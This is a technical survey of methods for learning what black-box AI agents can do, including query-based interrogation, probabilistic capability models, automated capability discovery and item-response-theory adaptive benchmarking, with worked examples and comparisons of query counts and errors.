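In Logistics, picking one model out of 7^108 takes 303 bits of information. Under the log₂ N bound, guaranteeing this with yes/no queries would take at least 304 tests, but the algorithm needed 68. This is consistent with the bound because each answer gives more than a yes or no: it includes how far the agent got and the whole final state, with a value for every fact. If all 7^108 models were possible, each answer would have contributed about 4.5 bits on average.

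The true figure is probably lower, since many facts are irrelevant to many actions. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) gives a tighter count for six of the domains. It counts elements, each of which is one fact's role in either the precondition or the effect of one action. Gripper has 20 elements, two for each relevant pair of an action and a fact, so it has ten such pairs, not 15, and 7^10 possible models. By this count, an answer contributed between 1.3 and 1.7 bits in the six domains, slightly more than the maximum of one bit from a yes/no query.

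By their count, the algorithm used roughly one query per element: 17 queries for 20 elements in Gripper, 134 for 134 in Termes and 370 for 402 in Rovers. The 370 queries in Rovers are about what one would expect from someone working through a checklist of 402 questions, though they are very few compared with the number of possible models.

A fixed checklist could be shorter if the evaluator already knows one situation in which each action works. The evaluator runs the action there, then repeats it once for every relevant fact, with only that fact reversed. If the action now fails, the fact is part of the precondition, and the first run shows whether the action changes it. If the action still works, comparing the two final states shows its effect on the fact. This takes one run per action plus one per action-fact pair, or 13 runs for Gripper and 210 for Rovers. In the six domains, the checklist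 would need between 24% and 45% fewer runs than the algorithm did, and all of them could take place at the same time.

This calculation leaves out the work of finding a state in which each action succeeds, but the algorithm's query count leaves out similar work. The algorithm receives up to 60 starting states per domain, which the agent produces through random walks that don't count as queries. A stronger objection is that reversing one fact may create a state that the simulator can't represent, such as one in which a truck has no location. Still, most of the saving seems to come from assuming that a precondition is a plain list of requirements, each of which the evaluator can check separately. Choosing queries adaptively adds little to that saving, at least once the evaluator has seen every action succeed.

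Verma and colleagues also tested the algorithm on two simulated games, Sokoban and Doors, in which the agent reported each state as an image and separate classifiers translated the images into facts. The algorithm again found the correct models, with an average of 201 queries for Sokoban and 252 for Doors. The figure for Doors is surprising because the game has only ten facts and two actions, which makes at most 40 elements. Verma and colleagues write that their experiments never needed as many queries as there are elements, and they don't explain this exception.

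An evaluator would need far fewer queries if the agent could explain why it failed. In *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions*, Verma and Srivastava (2021) analyse queries where the agent names the preconditions of the failed action. The evaluator then needs two queries per action, one that fails and one that succeeds, or about 12 for Logistics. However, these queries require more work from the agent. An agent with no explicit model of its own actions would have to try the action in every possible state before it could answer. For an ordinary query, it only has to run a plan, and the plans in these experiments were at most three actions long.

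### Asking compared with watching

A passive learner can learn only from what the agent happens to do. Verma and Srivastava give the example of a delivery agent that has only ever handled blue crates. Someone who learns from its records may conclude that the agent can deliver only blue crates. One test with a red crate would correct this mistake, but more records of blue crates would not.

Verma and colleagues compared their algorithm with FAMA, a passive learner from 2019, which they gave random sequences of three actions. FAMA sometimes came close to the correct model sooner, but its accuracy rose and fell as more sequences arrived, so an evaluator would not have known when to stop. The interrogation algorithm took less time per query and settled on the correct model. FAMA also ran out of memory on Freecell and Barman, and it could not learn the Termes model because it assumes that preconditions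 never require a fact to be false.

This is weak evidence that choosing queries well helps, because the two systems differ in how they learn as well as in the data they receive. FAMA's memory problems and its assumption about preconditions would have hurt it with any data. Random sequences may also put a passive learner at an unfair disadvantage. *Learning STRIPS Action Models with Classical Planning* (2019) reports accurate models from five examples per domain when the examples included complete plans, though it calls generating informative examples an open issue.

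A cleaner comparison would keep the learner the same and change only the data. Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian (2026) did this in *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration*, using a method called OHCAM that picks actions on which its remaining hypotheses disagree. In their setting, a robot learns how its own environment works without an outside evaluator, but it also has to choose what to try next. Several learners solved more tasks when trained on OHCAM's data than on data from random actions. After 100 actions, OHCAM did about as well with its own data as with demonstrations from an expert planner that knew the true model. This supports choosing tests by disagreement rather than at random, but it doesn't show that disagreement would beat a well-designed fixed list.

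### What the guarantee assumes

Verma and colleagues prove that their algorithm always finishes and that every model it returns is functionally equivalent to the agent's true model. It may return more than one model if no query can distinguish them. Either way, the evaluator can predict the outcome of plans the agent has never run.

The proof rests on several assumptions. The same action in the same state must always have the same outcome, and the evaluator must be able to see the whole state. A simulator must be able to start from the states the algorithm chooses. The evaluator must know the names of the agent's actions and supply a vocabulary of facts, each with a definition that a computer can check. The true model must also be in the hypothesis class, which means that plain lists of requirements and effects in that vocabulary can describe the agent. *Data Efficient Paradigms for Personalized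 Assessment of Black-Box Taskable AI Systems* (Verma, 2024) describes a successor for agents with random outcomes, but the other assumptions are also hard to meet.

The last one can fail without anyone noticing. Verma and colleagues introduce their method with a customer who wonders whether a grocery robot would carry refrigerated items in a regular bag during summer. Suppose such a robot accepts milk if it has a cool bag or if the weather is cold. A test with a regular bag in winter succeeds, so the evaluator concludes that the cool bag isn't a requirement. A test with a cool bag in summer also succeeds, so the evaluator concludes that cold weather isn't a requirement either. The only model left is one in which neither matters, and it wrongly predicts that the robot will take milk in a regular bag in summer. The format can't express "or", so the correct description was never among the candidates.

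Aineto and Scala's algorithm raises an alarm when the observations have eliminated every model, and a test with a regular bag in summer would trigger it. But the algorithm also accepts a model as correct once it is the only one left, which in this example would happen after two successful deliveries. An evaluator who stopped there would never run the third test. The remedy is to run more tests after the search ends, particularly on combinations that no earlier query covered.

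Jewett and colleagues show that a learner can perform badly when it considers the wrong class of models. They tested OLAM, an active learner limited to STRIPS models, in six domains where an action's effect can depend on circumstances. For example, wiping a plate cleans it only if the sponge is clean. After learning from 100 actions, OLAM solved none of the evaluation tasks in five of the domains. OHCAM, whose hypotheses include such conditions, solved between 70% and 100% of the tasks in all six.

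OHCAM relaxes two of the usual assumptions. It begins with simple hypotheses and adds conditions only when the simple ones stop fitting the data, so the evaluator doesn't have to decide in advance how complicated the correct hypothesis may be. It also lowers the probability of a hypothesis that makes a wrong prediction instead of eliminating it, so a single faulty observation can't permanently remove the correct model. The interrogation algorithm lacks this protection because it never reconsiders a discarded model.

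A model that only lists what each instruction does may be a poor guide to what the agent can achieve. In a video game the instructions are keystrokes, and two agents with the same keys can differ enormously in skill. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021), in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, therefore extend the method to results such as defeating a monster. They first watch the agent play and record the changes it causes, in terms a user would understand. Then they ask it to get from one state to another by any means it has, and use its successes and failures to complete the description of each capability.

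These descriptions come much closer to what evaluators usually mean by capability. In a user study, people answered questions about the agent faster and more accurately with them than with a list of its keystrokes. The queries also became harder for some agents to answer. Agents that followed a fixed policy often could not reach the requested states, so in almost every case they needed more queries than agents that searched for a route. The method still assumes a deterministic agent and a fully visible state.

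### Re-testing an agent after a change

A complete model goes out of date as soon as someone updates the agent. Nayyar and colleagues use the example of a planetary rover that could collect rock samples whenever its battery was at least half full. After an update it needs a full battery, and mission planners who don't know this will keep sending it on trips that fail. Their system, DAAISy, starts from the old model and tries to ask only about the parts that may have changed, rather than interrogating the rover again from the beginning.

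To find those parts, it compares the old model with a short record of the updated agent's actions. New abilities are easy to spot, because the agent does something that is impossible under the old model. Lost abilities are harder to spot, because a record of successful actions doesn't show what the agent can no longer do. Nayyar and colleagues address this by having the agent plan optimally. If the old model contains a shorter route between two states than the one the agent took, the agent can presumably no longer take it. DAAISy then finds the first action at which the two routes differ and marks everything about that action as uncertain. Finally, it questions the agent about the uncertain elements, much as the original algorithm does.

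The experiments used one record of ten actions per domain. The table shows the average number of queries when half of all elements had changed. The column for full interrogation shows the number of queries the original algorithm needed to match DAAISy's accuracy, so its figures are lower than those for a complete model.

| Domain | Elements | DAAISy | Full interrogation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
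| Rovers | 402 | 61.0 | 316.0 | 5.2 |
| Termes | 134 | 27.0 | 115.0 | 4.3 |
| Blocksworld | 52 | 11.4 | 40.0 | 3.5 |
| Satellite | 50 | 9.0 | 34.0 | 3.8 |
| Miconic | 36 | 7.7 | 32.0 | 4.2 |
| Gripper | 20 | 6.5 | 15.0 | 2.3 |

DAAISy needed 2.3 to 5.2 times fewer queries, with the largest reduction in the largest domain. It needed even fewer queries when less had changed. The two methods compared here question the agent in nearly the same way, unlike those in the comparison with FAMA, so the reduction can be attributed to the old model and the short record.

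DAAISy is less accurate than full interrogation, though, because it asks about an element only if the record gives some reason to suspect a change. It therefore misses changes to anything the agent didn't do in those ten actions. Its models were nearly accurate for Gripper and Blocksworld as long as no more than 40% of the elements had changed. Beyond 50%, Nayyar and colleagues report an accuracy of at least 70% in five of the six domains. This is better than keeping the old model, which would be less than half right by then, but it leaves up to three elements in ten wrong. Full interrogation gets all of them right if it runs to the end.

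This may be a good tradeoff for a developer who has made a small update and mainly wants to know what it did. It is a worse one for someone who has to be sure that the agent has not lost a particular ability, since the record may not show the loss. That person could add a few direct tests of the ability, which would use far fewer queries than starting again. Nayyar and colleagues do not say how much an agent must change before a full interrogation becomes the better choice. An evaluator would have trouble applying such a threshold anyway, because the amount of change is one of the things the test is meant to measure.

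## Learning what language-model and robot agents can do when outcomes are random

The Agent Interrogation Algorithm works only for agents without randomness, which rules out most robots and most agents built on language models. Later algorithms from an overlapping group of researchers first determine which outcomes are possible, which a single observation can often settle. They then estimate how likely each outcome is by counting how often it occurs.

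### Running each query several times

*Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) presents an algorithm called Query-based Autonomous Capability Estimation (QACE) for learning what an agent can do when outcomes are random. In the paper's example, a café robot tries to pick up a can when its arm is empty, its battery is charged and it is next to the can. It ends up holding the can in 70% of attempts, loses its charge in 20%, and nothing happens in the other 10%.

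A fixed plan is a poor test of such a robot, because the evaluator can't know which state will follow each step. A QACE query therefore consists of a starting state and a policy, a rule that gives the next instruction for every state that may arise. One policy might be to pick up an item whenever the robot's arm is empty and to take whatever it is holding to the dishwasher. The robot runs the policy five times in a simulator.

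Because a probability can take any value between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many possible models of the robot, so QACE ignores probabilities at first. Like the interrogation algorithm, it works through the facts and capabilities looking for tests on which two candidate descriptions disagree, but its planner searches for a policy instead of a fixed plan. If the battery goes flat in even one run, QACE discards the candidate in which picking up a can has no effect on the battery. At the end, it sets each outcome's probability to the share of times that outcome occurred. The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of facts times the number of capabilities.

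An outcome that never occurs in testing may be rare rather than impossible. Five runs would miss the 20% battery failure about a third of the time. QACE is less likely to miss it than this suggests, because each capability appears in at least two queries per fact. The café robot has five facts, so at five runs per query, each capability gets at least 50 runs, which would almost certainly reveal the failure.

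Verma and colleagues compared QACE with GLIB, an algorithm that explores by sending the agent towards distant goals, on four simulated agents. QACE needed at most 4% of the samples that one version of GLIB took to reach its final accuracy. GLIB did marginally better on only one of the four, a warehouse robot. The reduction in samples can't all be credited to better queries, because GLIB also stores what it learns in a different format. The comparison therefore changes both the learner and the tests, as did the comparison between the interrogation algorithm and FAMA. The four agents ran on models from planning competitions, written in the same kind of language that QACE uses for its hypotheses, so the true description was always among the candidates.

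### Finding capabilities nobody listed

QACE needs the names of the agent's capabilities as input. These are known for a robot with a fixed menu of commands, but a language-model agent accepts any instruction, and nobody has a list of the ones it can carry out.

The video-game method from the previous section discovers the capabilities of agents without randomness by treating every observed change of state as a candidate capability. It merges candidates that differ only in the objects involved, so defeating a monster counts as the same capability anywhere on the map. Verma and colleagues prove that, given endless random recordings in which each capability has some chance of appearing, the method will eventually find every capability that the vocabulary can express, but they give no limit on how long this takes. *Learning AI-System Capabilities under Stochasticity* (Verma, Karia and colleagues,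 2023) extended discovery to agents with random outcomes.

*Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025) then applied the approach to agents built on language models. Its method, Probabilistic Capability Model Learning (PCML), starts with a random walk in a simulator. PCML turns each observed change into an intent, a result the evaluator can ask the agent to bring about by any means it has. It also extends intents to similar objects, so if the kitchen floor becomes clean, it adds cleaning the hall floor to the list of intents. It repeats this whenever new data arrive. PCML may miss an ability that never shows up in the random walk or a later test, and its guarantees cover only the capabilities it has discovered.

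### Two models at the edges of the data

Bramblett and colleagues illustrate what PCML learns with a floor-cleaning capability that has three possible outcomes, one with a probability of 50% and two with 25% each. To fill in the details, suppose the evaluator has asked a robot to clean a dry floor many times. Half of the attempts left the floor clean, a quarter left the floor clean but the battery empty, and a quarter changed nothing. Nobody has yet asked the robot to clean a wet floor.

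PCML summarises this evidence in two models. The pessimistic model contains only what the evaluator has observed, so it predicts that asking the agent to clean a wet floor will change nothing. The optimistic model contains everything the observations have not ruled out, so it allows the same three outcomes on a wet floor as on a dry one. Any other model that accounts for all the data lies between these two.

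Keeping only the two extreme hypotheses saves the evaluator from listing all the remaining ones or drawing a committee from them. If the two extremes agree about a state, so does every hypothesis between them, and testing that state can't eliminate any. Mitchell's original version-space method also stored only the most specific and most general hypotheses.

The next useful test is therefore to run the robot on a wet floor. If it produces the usual three outcomes there, the pessimistic model expands to include wet floors, and if it never succeeds, the optimistic model shrinks to exclude them. Either way, the two models then give the same prediction for wet floors.

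PCML's conditions can also contain "or", so it could describe the grocery robot that the interrogation algorithm got wrong. But because of this flexibility, a result in one state no longer proves anything about another.

### Searching for a revealing test

PCML searches for a policy on which the two models differ as much as possible. One of its measures is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that the models assign to each outcome. The distance is zero when both models make the same predictions. On the wet floor, the pessimistic model assigns "nothing changes" a probability of 100% and the optimistic model assigns it 25%, so the distance is 0.75.

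A revealing state may be many steps away. With ten capabilities and sequences of up to 20 steps, which is the limit in the experiments, there are about 10^20 sequences to consider. PCML therefore uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. The search works entirely with the two models and doesn't run the agent:

1. Starting from the current state, follow the most promising capabilities through the sequences explored so far.
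2. At the end of the explored part, add a capability that the search has not tried there.
3. Continue from there with random choices, and measure how far the two models' predictions diverge.
4. Use the result to update the value of every step that led there, then start again.

The search judges how promising each capability is by adding a bonus to its estimated value, with larger bonuses for capabilities it has tried less often. The bonus is √2 × √(ln N / n), where N is the number of visits to the state and n is the number of times the search has tried that capability there. Suppose that after 100 visits, "clean" has a value of 0.5 from 80 tries and "fill bucket" has a value of 0.3 from 20. Their scores are 0.84 and 0.98, so the search tries "fill bucket" next despite its lower estimated value. After 1,000 rounds, PCML turns the highest-valued choices into a policy.

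Bramblett and colleagues built two versions. PCML-E calculates the full probability distribution over states under each model. PCML-S instead follows individual sampled states, and only those that are possible under both models. It doesn't need to search past an outcome that only one model allows, because observing that outcome would already show that the other model is wrong.

The agent then runs the policy 25 times from the same starting state. PCML adds the results to its data and rebuilds both models. It usually begins the next query from one of the states the agent has just reached, favouring those the agent has rarely visited. PCML stops when time runs out or when 20 queries in a row have produced nothing new.

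### How much better than random testing?

The baseline used the same learning method but ran random sequences of 30 capabilities. Only the choice of tests differs, so this comparison is cleaner than the one between QACE and GLIB. To measure error, Bramblett and colleagues had each agent carry out a thousand more sequences and compared how often each outcome occurred with how often the learned model produced it.

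| Agent | Environment | Learning runs | Time limit | Error compared with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | MiniGrid, a 7×7 grid with locked doors, a key and lava | 5 | 12 hours | about 60% lower |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SayCan, a simulated robot arm with four blocks and a cup | 5 | 2 days | about 20% lower |
| Agent trained by reinforcement learning | Overcooked, a cooking game | 5 | 3 hours | about 60% lower (PCML-E) |

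Bramblett and colleagues also ran PCML ten times on each of several simpler problems. In Blocksworld, where a planning program stacks blocks, random testing needed 19 times as many capability executions as PCML to reach the same error. In a simulated emergency service, the agent could reach some states only through particular sequences. PCML found these sequences consistently, but the random tester did not.

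PCML's advantage was smallest with the most erratic agents, which included the robot arm and an agent that used the vision model Phi-4 to stack blocks from pictures. With them, PCML learned quickly at first and then stopped improving. A policy meant to reach an informative state helps little if the agent usually ends up in a different one.

The random tester was also a fairly weak baseline. It repeated each sequence of capabilities as many times as PCML repeated a policy, although 25 different sequences would probably have reached more states. It also couldn't adapt during a run, as a policy can. Bramblett and colleagues attribute much of PCML-S's success to policies that respond to what has just happened, so a random tester that steered towards rarely visited states might have narrowed the gap. As with OHCAM, it is still unknown whether PCML would beat a well-designed fixed list.

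The percentages are also relative, so they don't measure how accurate the learned models were. Before measuring the error, Bramblett and colleagues removed the rules under which a capability fails to achieve its intent, and every capability the agent never managed. The error therefore reflects how well PCML describes things the agent can do at least sometimes.

### What PCML found out about the agents

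The robot arm put the green block on top of the yellow one in about 6% of attempts. A benchmark with this task would also have shown a low score, but PCML recorded what happened in the failed attempts. In 40% of attempts the robot picked up the entire tower, and in others it knocked blocks down. Bramblett and colleagues trace many of the errors to the robot's object detector, which often mistakes the yellow block for the green one when the two are close together.

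A success rate this low is hard to estimate precisely. Even if an evaluator saw six successes in 100 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13%.

The grid-world agent fetched the blue key from the southwest quarter of the map 80% of the time when it started in the northwest, but failed when it started near the key. An evaluator searching for a single cut-off would have assumed that shorter trips are easier and skipped the short one after seeing the agent succeed on the long one. When Bramblett and colleagues asked this agent to go to the northwest quarter, it got there 10% of the time and tended to pick up a key and open a door unnecessarily.

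The same agent could pick up the key from some quarters but not others, even when the routes were equivalent. An earlier version of PCML failed because of this inconsistency, since it tried to learn general rules for all similar objects and places. QACE depends on such rules. It learned from a single problem with at most seven objects, and its models still held in problems with twice as many. With an inconsistent agent, an evaluator can't generalise this way and has to test each object and place separately, so the method reduces testing by less.

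When asked to put down block A, the planning program in Blocksworld always put it on block C if C was free, and otherwise on B. PCML describes this behaviour correctly, but someone reading the model could conclude that the program cannot put A on B while C is free, when in fact the program's way of breaking ties favours C. Bramblett and colleagues say that telling an agent's preferences apart from its real limits is an open problem. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to know what an agent can do, rather than what it usually does.

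### What the guarantees require

Theorem 1 in the first version of the paper states that the optimistic model is sound with respect to the data, which would mean that it predicts only transitions the evaluator has observed. That can't be right in general, because the model is meant to include transitions nobody has observed yet. The proof in the appendix instead shows that the model is complete, meaning that it includes every transition the evaluator has observed. The pessimistic model is both sound and complete.

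These properties relate the models to the data, but an evaluator wants to know whether the models match the agent. Bramblett and colleagues prove that they do if the vocabulary can express the agent's true behaviour, the optimistic and pessimistic models have become identical, and the evaluator has sampled every possible effect of each capability in each state. A later theorem omits the sampling condition from its statement, but its proof still relies on complete data.

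Sampling every effect is a demanding condition because neither model includes outcomes that nobody has seen. The optimistic model only extends known outcomes to new states. If the cleaning robot knocks over a vase in 1% of attempts, 25 runs will probably not show it, and the two models can then agree perfectly while both are wrong. The table gives the chance of never seeing an outcome when the evaluator repeats one capability in one state.

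| Probability of the outcome | Missed in 5 runs | Missed in 25 runs | Runs needed to see it with 95% certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 24% | 0.1% | 11 |
| 10% | 59% | 7% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 28% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 78% | 299 |

Later steps of a policy get fewer repetitions because random outcomes send the runs into different states. Of 25 runs that begin by cleaning the floor, only about six would reach the next step with an empty battery. Bramblett and colleagues also designed the search to look for unseen transitions instead of repeating known ones. The error therefore falls quickly, but rare accidents in familiar situations go undiscovered.

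The two models also need a great deal of testing to become identical, because they differ about every reachable state in which the agent has not yet tried a capability. Ten yes/no facts allow up to 1,024 states, so with 25 runs in each, one capability could take 25,600 runs. The interrogation algorithm, which assumed that conditions are plain lists of requirements, needed roughly two queries per fact, or about 20. PCML resembles the case in which any pattern of success is possible, where an adaptive tester needs as many tests as a fixed one to be certain. PCML instead saves time in reaching a good approximation.

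Testing will usually end before the pessimistic and optimistic models agree, so it matters which one the evaluator reports. PCML returns the pessimistic model, which Bramblett and colleagues consider safer for untested states. This suits a user who relies on the robot to finish a job, because the model includes only abilities the robot has shown. But if the worry is that an agent may be able to do something harmful, the pessimistic model is the less cautious choice, because it assumes the agent can't do what it has not yet done. The optimistic model would then be the better guide.

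A poor vocabulary can make the learned model misleading without causing any visible contradiction. In the grid world, PCML recorded only which quarter of the map the agent was in. If success also depends on the exact square, the learned model will represent that dependence as chance. Repeating the query may not expose the mistake, because all 25 runs start from the same position. Likewise, unless the vocabulary includes the distance between the blocks, the robot arm's 6% is an average that depends on where the blocks lay.

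Finally, PCML needs a simulator that can return to the same state repeatedly. This is easy in a grid world but often impossible for an agent that sends emails or changes a company's records. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (2026) raises this objection to active learning in general, arguing that an agent that operates live software can't be queried thousands of times. It proposes learning from two to ten recorded runs instead. Even where a simulator exists, PCML's rule for stopping early requires 500 runs that reveal nothing new. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average cost per run, these final runs alone would cost roughly $900.

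### Stronger agents and vocabularies written by language models

Bramblett and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, which were small models at the time and by late 2026 are far behind the best ones. Testing a more reliable agent would take fewer repetitions, and the agent might treat similar objects alike, which would let general rules save some testing again. But such an agent would also do many things that are hard to describe with a short list of yes/no facts, and each fact the evaluator adds doubles the number of states.

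Some researchers have avoided handwritten vocabularies by letting a language model decide what to test. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had GPT-4o invent tasks, attempt them and help score the answers. In each round, GPT-4o was given some of the saved tasks, proposed a new kind of task, and dropped the proposal if it was too similar to an existing one. After 5,000 rounds it had found 1,330 new tasks at about $0.10 each. One result that few people would have thought to look for was that GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row.

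Human reviewers found 92% of the tasks clear and valid, and they largely agreed with the automatic scores, though less so on very difficult tasks. About 20% of the proposals were still new at the end, so the list was far from complete. The method chooses tasks because they are new, regardless of whether different hypotheses about the agent predict different results. It therefore finds surprising abilities and failures but does not rule out others that its tasks miss.

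Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025), in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, add a rule for choosing what to test. They had OpenAI's o4-mini divide mathematics into 78 capabilities and write 8,529 tasks, and tested models including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their method uses descriptions of the capabilities to place them on a map, with similar ones close together. It tests a few capabilities, predicts the scores of the rest with a statistical model called a Gaussian process, and next tests the one whose predicted score is most uncertain. Each capability has about 109 tasks, so skipping a capability saves the evaluator a lot of work.

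This method is less adaptive than it seems. In a standard Gaussian process, the uncertainty about a point depends on which points the evaluator has tested, not on their scores. Unless the method adjusts its settings along the way, the evaluator could work out the whole order of testing beforehand. The method also assumes that scores change smoothly from one capability to the next. GPT-4o's success with the 17 clues and failure with simple arithmetic is a reason to doubt that.

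These two studies tested models on questions and short tasks. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that used the newer model DeepSeek V4 Flash to work through computer tasks in many steps. They recorded 20 runs of each task and had the same model sort the agent's actions and the results into categories, which serve as the vocabulary. An algorithm then merged points in the runs from which the agent tended to continue in the same way. The result is a Markov chain, a diagram of states with a probability for each move from one state to another.

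In one such chain, once the agent had found everything it needed, it finished the task immediately only 30% of the time and otherwise kept exploring first. A score would not have revealed this, since every recorded path ended in success. But Lopez-Miguel and colleagues learn only from recordings, which can't show what the agent would have done from a different starting point. An evaluator could use the categories as a vocabulary for active queries, which would remove much of the manual work in PCML. The categories would still come from only 20 runs, though, and an outcome with a 10% chance of occurring in each run has a 12% chance of never appearing in any of them.

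## Adaptive tests built on item response theory: ATLAS and Fluid Benchmarking

PCML and the interrogation algorithm start with no knowledge of the agent and try to describe everything it does. An evaluator who only wants to know how good a new model is can start from earlier models' results on the same benchmark. If nearly every model that answered question A correctly also answered question B correctly, a new model's success on A makes B almost redundant. Licensing exams for nurses and doctors already use such patterns among questions, or items, through computerized adaptive testing based on item response theory (IRT). Most attempts to apply this method to AI have tested language models on single questions rather than agents on long tasks.

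### A curve instead of a cut-off

IRT describes a model by one number, its ability θ, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer rises smoothly with ability. In the two-parameter logistic model (2PL), that chance is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a model succeeds half the time. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. Abilities have no natural unit, so analysts usually choose a scale on which the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. On an item with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, a model one unit above average succeeds 73% of the time, and one a unit below average succeeds 27% of the time. With a discrimination of 2, the figures are 88% and 12%. As discrimination increases, the curve approaches the sharp cut-off in the 16-length example.

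The three-parameter model (3PL) adds a floor, c, for items that weak models sometimes get right anyway:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

If a weak model guesses at random among four options, c is 0.25. Evaluators estimate a, b and c from the recorded answers of many earlier models, a step called calibration. To test a new model, they treat these values as known and estimate only its θ.

Each hypothesis is now a possible ability level, a point on a line, and implies a probability of success on every item. As in the search with unreliable results, answers shift probability between hypotheses instead of eliminating any. Suppose an evaluator considers only the abilities −1, 0 and 1, all equally likely, and gives an item with difficulty 0 and discrimination 2. If the model succeeds, the probability of the lowest ability falls from 33% to 8%, the middle one stays at 33% and the highest rises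 to 59%. The ability estimate, which is the average weighted by these probabilities, rises from 0 to 0.51. The evaluator then gives an item with difficulty 0.5 and the same discrimination, and the model fails. The probabilities, from lowest ability to highest, become 16%, 51% and 33%, and the estimate drops to 0.17.

### How many items a target precision takes

Fisher information measures how much more precise an item makes the ability estimate at a given ability. In the 2PL model it is a² × P × (1 − P), which is largest when the AI model being tested has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. A standard error of 0.3 therefore requires total information of about 1/0.3², or 11.1.

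| Items given | Information per item | Items needed for a standard error of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination 1, model succeeds half the time | 0.25 | 45 |
| Discrimination 1, model succeeds 90% of the time | 0.09 | 124 |
| Discrimination 2, model succeeds half the time | 1.00 | 12 |
| Discrimination 1, difficulty equal to ability, guessing floor of 0.25 | 0.15 | 75 |

An adaptive test applies this in a loop:

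1. Assume an average ability and give an item of about that difficulty.
2. Update the ability estimate after the answer.
3. Calculate the information of every unused item at the new estimate, and give the most informative one.
4. Stop when the standard error reaches the target or the budget runs out.

In the table's example, perfectly matching item difficulty to ability cuts the test from 124 items to 45, and using sharper items cuts it further to 12. Only the matching requires adaptation. A fixed test can also use sharper items, which account for much of the saving.

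For agents, even that reduction may save little money, because failed attempts tend to cost more than successful ones. At GPT-6 Astra's average costs on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, an adaptive test of 45 tasks, each with an even chance of success, would cost about $17,200, and a test of 124 tasks, each with a 90% chance, would cost about $19,500. The adaptive test would run 64% fewer tasks but cost only 12% less.

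The share of correct answers on an adaptive test is not a benchmark score, because strong and weak models both get about half of their items right when the items are well matched to their ability. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), which tries adaptive testing on an agent that its developers keep changing, also warns of this. It calibrates items on the agent's earlier runs, partly with the simpler Rasch model, in which all items have the same discrimination. To recover a benchmark score, evaluators combine the observed answers with the IRT model's predictions for the skipped items. If they gave 41 of 5,600 items, predictions make up more than 99% of the reconstructed score.

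### ATLAS on five benchmarks

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) present ATLAS in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, which is unrelated to the study of recorded agent runs also called ATLAS. They used answers from the Open LLM Leaderboard, an archived public ranking with results for thousands of models. They removed items that more than 95% of models got right and items on which results barely correlated with overall scores. For each of five benchmarks, they then calibrated a 3PL model on 3,467 to 4,680 language models and tested the method on the remaining tenth.

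ATLAS chooses at random among the five most informative items, so that different tests don't all rely on the same few questions. It stops when the standard error reaches a target of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, but always gives between 30 and 500 items. The average number of items ranged from 30 to 89 across the benchmarks and targets. The table shows the results for the strictest target, 0.1. Ability errors are in units of θ, and score errors are in percentage points of accuracy.

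| Benchmark | Items available | Items used by ATLAS | Ability error, ATLAS | Ability error, 100 random items | Score error, ATLAS | Score error, 100 random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 1,045 | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 627 | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| GSM8K | 1,306 | 70 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
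| ARC | 839 | 89 | 0.084 | 0.183 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

The figure of 0.157 for HellaSwag is an average error on an ability scale that runs from about −3 to 3, and it corresponds to two percentage points of accuracy. The error depends on how one calculates a model's "true" ability from the full set of items. When Li and colleagues switched to another standard estimator for this reference value, the error fell to 0.087.

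ATLAS estimated ability at least as well as 100 random items did on every benchmark, and it used fewer items. The random items estimated accuracy better on three of the five benchmarks. The difference in the number of items explains part of this, but probably not the result on GSM8K. Cutting a random sample from 100 items to 70 should raise its error on GSM8K by about a fifth, to 3.1 points, but ATLAS's error was 3.9 points.

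Li and colleagues also compared ATLAS with fixed subsets from TinyBenchmarks and MetaBench. TinyBenchmarks, with about 100 items per benchmark, had a larger ability error than ATLAS on all five benchmarks. MetaBench offers two subsets per benchmark, and both did badly on HellaSwag, with ability errors of 0.514 and 1.570. On GSM8K, the better MetaBench subset beat ATLAS with an error of 0.096, but it used 249 items. The ability comparison is somewhat biased towards ATLAS, because the reference abilities come from its own calibration. On accuracy, TinyBenchmarks did slightly better than ATLAS on HellaSwag and ARC, and clearly better on GSM8K.

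ATLAS looks strongest on the "Information Efficiency Score", which multiplies a method's relative error by its relative number of items, so lower is better. This score favors short tests even when their items are chosen at random. A random sample of 25 items has about twice the error of a random sample of 100, so it would score 0.5 against the larger sample's 1.

At the loosest target, ATLAS used 30 to 32 items on all five benchmarks, so the minimum of 30 usually set the test's length. The stopping rule matters more when items are scarce. The college chemistry part of MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, had only 77 usable items, and ATLAS needed all of them to reach a standard error of 0.1. Loosening the target to 0.3 cut the test to 18 items but quadrupled the error in the ability estimate.

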